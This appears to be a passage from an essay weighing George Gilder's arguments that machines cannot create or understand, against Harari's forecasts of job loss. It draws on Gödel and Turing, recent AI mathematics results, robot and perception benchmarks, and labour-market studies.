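Turing meant something different by an oracle. In 1936 he proved that some questions have no algorithm that always answers them. The best known is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. In his doctoral thesis, published in 1939, he imagined a machine that could pause and put such questions to an oracle. *AI Evolves the Turing Machine* quotes his only comment on the oracle's nature, that "it cannot be a machine". Turing said this because the oracle answers questions no machine can settle. Although the remark resembles Gilder's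 view, Turing didn't suggest that a human mind could answer such questions, and programmers have no general method for the halting problem either.

Turing's oracle also does not write programs. It answers questions from a machine that already has a program, and ordinary computers run without an oracle. Chaitin's model of evolution does use such an oracle to reject programs that would never stop, but the mutations are random. Even a machine with an oracle can't answer every question, so adding an oracle does not remove incompleteness. A useful program may well need an author, but neither Gödel nor Turing proved that it does.

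The philosopher J. R. Lucas made a more careful argument from Gödel in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed it. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025), which supports the argument, sets out Lucas's version. Suppose a human mind is equivalent to a formal system M. Then M has a Gödel statement G(M), which is true but M cannot prove. A human can see that G(M) is true, so the mind can do something M can't and is not equivalent to M. Because M could be any formal system, Lucas concludes that the mind is not a computer.

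The standard reply, which Hilary Putnam made before Lucas published, is that people can see only that *if* M is consistent, then G(M) is true, and M can prove that too. To conclude that G(M) is true, they would have to know that M is consistent. If M were a complete description of someone's mathematical ability, it would be far too complicated for them to know that.

People may not even be consistent, since they make mistakes and hold conflicting beliefs. Turing told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that a machine expected to be infallible could not also be intelligent. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley wrote a Gödel statement about Lucas: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself, and nobody would conclude from this that he has no mind.

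Gerard uses a different reply, from the logician Torkel Franzén, who wrote that "human thought" has no formally defined axioms or rules to which the theorem could apply. Lucas could answer that this is just what he was trying to show, but what a language model writes has no such axioms or rules either. Although the model's hardware follows exact rules, its sentences include guesses and errors and don't form a consistent set of theorems. Gödel's limit on what a consistent system can prove therefore doesn't restrict what a fallible program can guess and then check.

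Gödel himself concluded more cautiously in 1951 that either the mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that no human mind can ever solve. He hoped for the first but did not claim to have proved it. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, argues that no mathematical argument against the idea that thought is computable is as widely accepted as the proof about the halting problem. He was writing the "yes" side of a debate book, but he describes the field fairly on this point.

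### Two surprises in the autumn of 2026

In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The solver is given a list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, and must decide whether any choice of values satisfies them all. Trying every choice for n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis said that any faster method would still take time exponential in n. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported that the model's algorithm takes time roughly proportional to exp(n/√log n), which grows more slowly than any exponential in n. The gain is mostly theoretical, because even with a million variables √log n is only about 3.7.

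Lance Fortnow discussed the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, on the blog Computational Complexity (2026). The result came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow doubts that he will live to see anyone, "man or machine", prove P ≠ NP, the conjecture that computers can't quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check.

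The other result is about multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers. The method taught in schools takes about n³ steps, and decades of work had brought the exponent down to about 2.37. In October OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and in November it released an AI-generated proof that no arithmetic method can do better. Many experts had expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2, as Andreas Maier wrote in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). Bill Gasarch, Fortnow's co-blogger at Computational Complexity, had thought it might be 2.25, but wrote that "it never occurred to me" that anyone would prove it. He notes that the proof covers only methods that use the four operations of arithmetic, and that nobody has proved the same limit for computation in general.

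In Shannon's terms, the result carried 6.6 bits of surprise for a mathematician who had given 9/4 one chance in a hundred, and no machine had broken down. In 2023, according to Mind Matters, Gilder said that ChatGPT is "not fundamentally creative" but "a consensus engine" that projects old patterns into the future. The result also counts against that description, because an engine that merely repeated the consensus on matrix multiplication would have answered 2.

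Gilder could reply that people supplied the questions and the axioms. He would be right about the questions behind these two results, which computer scientists had been asking for decades. People also chose the rules of proof and wrote most of the models' training data. But a doctoral student also usually gets the axioms, and often the question, from other people, and still gets credit for the answer. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was creative even though Fermat posed the problem.

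The division of labour is also less clear than this reply suggests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* described an employee asking a research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The model failed, but it improved a longstanding result about what fraction of the zeros obey the hypothesis. Anthropic adds that the model was sceptical of its finding at first and arrived at the result after "some encouraging prompts". So a person chose the topic and kept the work going, but the model made progress on a problem that the person had not posed. It is still fair to ask whether machines can invent questions that mathematicians will care about for decades, but information theory can't answer that.

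### The ARC scores

Gilder's most recent evidence, in his summer 2026 *Claremont Review* article, is a test result. He writes that creativity is "measured by surprising anomalies" and cites the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the software engineer François Chollet introduced in 2019 to measure how well a system picks up an unfamiliar skill. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Gilder reports that language models grew ten-thousandfold between 2019 and 2024 while their scores stayed close to zero, and that a version of GPT-4 scored around 5 percent.

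Those figures were out of date well before he published them. In December 2024 Chollet announced that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model had scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with far more computing. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original test. The older scores do support the narrower claim that making models bigger was not enough. The o3 preview had trained on some of the public puzzles, and did better largely because it worked through long chains of reasoning before it answered. But the later scores are evidence that machines can acquire new skills, if scores on these tests are evidence either way.

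## Whether machines can surpass and replace people without understanding

Gilder's other main argument is about meaning, and it would hold even if machines could create. He says that computers handle symbols, which mean nothing until a mind connects them with the things they stand for. He takes the idea from Charles Sanders Peirce, an American philosopher and logician who died in 1914.

### Twelve eggs and a game of Go

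Peirce held that meaning involves a sign, the object it stands for, and an interpretant that connects them. Mind Matters gives the example of someone who looks at a carton of eggs and thinks "12". The eggs are the object and the number is the sign, but they are different things, so something has to link them. Gilder takes the interpretant to be a person's mind.

Peirce's own idea was broader. He used "interpretant" to mean the effect a sign produces, such as a thought or an action, not the person who has the thought. In a 1908 letter he described it as an effect "upon a person", then called those words "a sop to Cerberus", because he despaired of making his broader conception understood. A packing machine that counts twelve eggs and closes the lid also responds to a sign. Scholars can dispute whether Peirce would have called that interpretation, but his three-part scheme does not by itself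 require a conscious mind.

Gilder applies the scheme to Go, the board game in which Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Physically, the players are only arranging black and white stones. "With no interpretant, there is no strategy and no symbolic meaning," he writes in a passage of *Gaming AI* that Mind Matters quotes. He adds that there is also no game, and no winning or losing, without an interpretant.

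In his podcast with Marks, Gilder gave another reason to discount AlphaGo's victory. In Go, he said, "the symbols and the objects are the same" (Mind Matters has the transcript). The stones don't stand for anything outside the game, so a program that records their positions has the whole game in its memory and needs only speed to win. Elsewhere, people have to apply symbols to a reality that differs from them. A map of California, for example, leaves out nearly everything in California and goes out of date.

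These two reasons are in tension. If AlphaGo has no interpretant and still beat Lee, then winning at Go does not require one. Gilder's case against machines replacing people therefore has to rest on the gap between map and territory. AlphaFold, another DeepMind program, has already crossed one such gap. It predicts the shape of a protein, which is a physical object and not a symbol, from its chemical sequence, and biologists can check the prediction by measuring the protein's real shape in a laboratory.

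### The six assumptions

Near the end of *Gaming AI*, Gilder lists six assumptions that he attributes to believers in the singularity. Kadykalo reproduces the list, which in plain words runs:

1. Modelling: a computer can model a brain deterministically.
2. Big data: a larger dataset is always better, with no diminishing returns.
3. Binary reality: reliable links exist between maps and territories, and between symbols and their objects.
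4. Ergodicity: in the world, the same inputs always produce the same outputs.
5. Locality: people's actions reflect only the physical forces acting directly on them.
6. Digital time: time is objective and advances in separate steps.

As the Independent Institute reviewer understands Gilder, a silicon mind is impossible if even one of these assumptions is false. Harari needs only the first, and he can drop the word "deterministically" from it because he allows that chance plays a part in human decisions. The dataist he describes holds the second, but Harari himself argues against it in *Nexus*. The third matters to his claim that an outside algorithm could know people better than they know themselves, because their emails and heart rates would have to be a fair guide to their lives. A rough guide might be enough, since he requires only that Google make better decisions than the average human.

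The last two describe computers poorly. In Mind Matters' *Do Time and Space Mean the Same Thing to Humans* (2020), Gilder explains locality as the belief that minds respond to local inputs and not to "imagined or remembered outcomes". But computers have memories, and a Go program chooses a move by examining positions that could arise later in the game. As for time, weather forecasters simulate the atmosphere's continuous motion in small steps, and shorter steps bring the simulation closer to the equations that describe that motion. Gilder would have to show that thinking depends on differences too fine for any step to capture.

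He also misuses the word "ergodicity", giving it the definition of determinism. In mathematics, a random process is ergodic if the averages over one long run match the averages over all possible runs. Tosses of a fair coin are ergodic because any long series comes out close to half heads, even though the same toss does not always give the same result. A device that picks 0 or 1 at random when switched on, then prints that digit forever, is perfectly predictable after the first digit. It is not ergodic, because each run averages 0 or 1, while the average over many such devices is one half.

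Gilder's underlying complaint seems to be that AI developers expect the future to resemble their data. A process is called "stationary" if its statistics stay the same over time. Many things in the world are not stationary, and machine-learning researchers also worry about this problem, which they call distribution shift.

### Twelve watts and 302 neurons

Gilder also compares brains and computers by the power they use. He writes that a person playing Go runs on "twelve to fourteen watts", while the computer uses "the gigawatt clouds of Google data centers". This compares one brain with a whole company's data centers. AlphaGo Zero, which beat the earlier AlphaGo by 100 games to 0, played on a single machine with four of Google's specialised chips. Such a machine needs roughly a kilowatt, about 70 times as much as the brain, whereas a gigawatt would be about 70 million times as much. Training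 the program took far more power than playing.

Either way, the figure measures energy use, and needing a power station would not stop a machine from thinking. Employers don't pay for a brain's energy either, which at 14 watts comes to a cent or two of electricity for an eight-hour day. They compare wages with the price of having a machine do the same work, and on that comparison Gilder may be right about robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a company that ranks robot-control systems, projects that within a year the best system could finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test. Each task would take minutes and cost about $12, which is more than most people earn in that time for putting things away.

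In Mind Matters' *Has the Singularity Been Called Off?*, Gilder also says that a map of all the connections in one human brain would take about a zettabyte (10²¹ bytes), as much as a map of the whole internet. A zettabyte is roughly the size of the microscope images needed to trace the wiring. Researchers at Harvard and Google collected 1.4 petabytes when they imaged a cubic millimetre of human brain, and a whole brain has more than a million cubic millimetres. A list of the connections would be much smaller. If a brain has 100 trillion connections and each takes ten bytes to record, the list would fill one petabyte, a millionth of Gilder's figure.

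Gilder's argument is stronger when he says that a wiring diagram does not explain a mind. His example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. In a passage reproduced in Mind Matters' *Maps Are Not Territories and Reality Needn’t Follow Our Rules*, he quotes Anthony Stretton, who had studied nematode nerves for four decades. Stretton said the diagram did not reveal how the worm's brain works, and that in many ways he "knew" more when he started. The Independent Institute reviewer lists what the diagram leaves out, including the strength of the connections and the chemicals that change how neurons behave. Later work supports this point. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues at Princeton stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and found that signals often spread in ways the researchers could not have predicted from the wiring, partly because some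 signals travel outside it.

But Gilder also wrote that the worm's nervous system was the only one anyone had mapped in detail, which is no longer true. In 2024 researchers published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons. A simple simulation built from it correctly predicted many of the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts when it tastes sugar. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion connections. The team had first recorded the activity of some 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, and found that neurons with similar responses tend to connect with each other. So a map combined with recordings explains much more than a map alone. No one has yet explained a whole brain this way, but Harari's forecast about jobs does not depend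 on it, since nobody built AlphaGo or a language model by copying a wiring diagram.

### Gilder's better answer

The argument about meaning has the same problem. Harari's forecast requires only that machines be intelligent, not that they be conscious, so it can hold even if AlphaGo "did not know that it was playing a game", as Mind Matters says.

Gilder's better answer is about performance. If no one consciously bridges the gap between symbols and things, he writes, "the gap fills up with noise" (Mind Matters quotes the passage at length). A system that learns from records of the past takes in slightly wrong measurements and multiplies the errors. When many people interpret the same symbols, each can catch the others' mistakes. In his 2026 review, Gilder adds Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers play chess easily but have great difficulty with a walk in the hills, which people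 find easy. He concludes that AI depends on human intellect "to explore the world".

This version predicts that machines will do well at games, mathematics and code, but go wrong in places like streets and kitchens. The way errors accumulate supports Gilder, because a system that gets each step right 97 percent of the time will complete twenty steps without a mistake only 54 percent of the time. But this argument assumes that the system never notices and corrects a mistake, so its strength depends on whether correction requires a mind or only good feedback.

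### Cars and robots

Gilder's own remarks on driverless cars suggest that they need feedback from their surroundings. According to Kadykalo, Gilder says a car cannot trust a map from the past and has to take in the road as it is now, with its animals, fog and ice. He says such cars need faster and more sensitive vision. Engineers can work on this by improving sensors and software, without giving the car a mind.

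Self-driving cars have made progress. Waymo, Google's sister company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million miles of this driving with human driving in the same places and found about 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. Waymo has an interest in the result, but its cars plainly cope with traffic that no map contains. They still drive only within areas the company has mapped. The industry calls this Level 4; Level 5 would mean driving anywhere. In 2020 Mind Matters correctly said that the serious companies were working on Level 4.

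One incident closely fits Gilder's account. In December 2025 a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote worker a request for confirmation, and that too many requests had come in at once. The system fell back on people to interpret conditions that departed from the usual pattern.

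Household robots are further behind, as Moravec's paradox would suggest. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models' control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times, could keep only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at the dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack.

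Gilder could add that a simulation is itself a map. Scores on real robots are lower but rising quickly. The robotics company XDOF had two-armed robots attempt 16 tasks, 30 times each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 percent of the time, against 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves. A failure in this field is therefore poor evidence of a permanent limit. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a designer of robot challenges admits that he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do by sight alone. He had thought that spreading peanut butter would take a sense of touch, but it took only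 more demonstrations, which people supplied by steering a robot through the task hundreds of times.

A robot test called RoboColiseum, also run in simulation, comes closest to testing whether errors build up. Another Chinese report, 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, describes trials in which the researchers withheld information from the system. Without feedback on how far its movements had missed, its success at following instructions fell from 90 to 80 percent, and its average time rose from about 33 minutes to 58. Without a record of its earlier actions, it put a block into a box in two of four layouts, compared with all four when it had the record. In both failures, it picked up the block but then kept repeating the same unsuccessful move.

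So errors do build up when a machine cannot check its actions against the world, as Gilder says. But the researchers had taken away data, and could put it back. The same report has an example that supports his argument better, in which a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, and lifted it properly only after a person told it to hold the handles.

### Seeing what is there

The current evidence most favourable to Gilder concerns perception, where a system first turns things into symbols. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question.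 Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

Other tests also point to perception as the main problem. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tests intuitive judgements about pictures, and of 8,573 failures, 53 percent came from perception and only 5 percent from abstract reasoning. On tasks that at least five models failed, typically 80 percent of the failing models went wrong for the same reason. This supports what Gilder says about many minds checking each other, because a second model is a poor check on the first if both miss the same thing. Counting is especially hard for models. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), before an update that added GPT-6 Astra, all eight models failed on 61.8 percent of the counting questions in all three runs.

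People make systematic mistakes of their own, though. *FlowBench* (2026) includes questions about where things in a scene are after something has moved. People answered 84 percent correctly when the movement made no difference to the answer, but only 68.5 percent when it did. On one type of question, every wrong answer they gave had been correct before the movement. Gilder accuses AI of looking at the world in a rear-view mirror, and people made the same kind of mistake here. On the photographs of real scenes, GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category, although the model and the people answered different subsets of the questions. In the simulated scenes, people beat all the standard models.

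### More jobs or a useless class

Gilder does not expect people to run out of work. "The more technology, the more jobs," he told the news site Silicon Republic in 2023. He argued that employers hire people because they are productive, and that technology makes them more productive. He looks forward to robots taking over manual work, which he thinks most people find oppressive. He expects AI to take over functions in banking or teaching while people keep the decisions that call for creativity.

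Harari and Gilder both expect new jobs, but they disagree about whether people will do them better than machines. History can't settle this, because earlier machines left most work involving language and judgement to people. Gilder is confident that people will do better because he believes machines can't create. He also describes a future of "more entrepreneurs and fewer workers", which he counts as a gain in liberty. Openings for entrepreneurs may not be much comfort to Harari's 40-year-old cashier.

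Neither Gilder nor Harari dwells on the possibility that machines could do everything better than people but be too scarce or expensive to do it all. People would then still find work, but no employer would pay a person more than a machine would cost for the same task. Employment could therefore stay high while wages fell.

Some early evidence comes from *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, a 2025 study in which Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of pay and hours. By the end of 2024, chatbots had made no measurable difference to pay or hours, and workers who used them saved about 3 percent of their time. These results are far from both Harari's useless class and the leap in productivity that Gilder expects. Gilder is right that AI creates tasks, since about 8 percent of the workers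 had new ones, including teachers who now had to check whether pupils had used ChatGPT for their homework.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, found a clearer effect in American payroll records. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. The losses were concentrated where AI tends to do the task itself instead of helping a person do it. Other changes in the economy may explain part of the fall, and both studies mostly describe chatbots, not systems that carry out whole jobs on their own. Still, the pattern is some evidence against Gilder's claim that AI posed no threat to jobs. It also differs somewhat from what Harari feared. He worried about the 40-year-old cashier who could not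 retrain, but in these records older workers in the same occupations mostly kept their jobs, while employers hired fewer newcomers.
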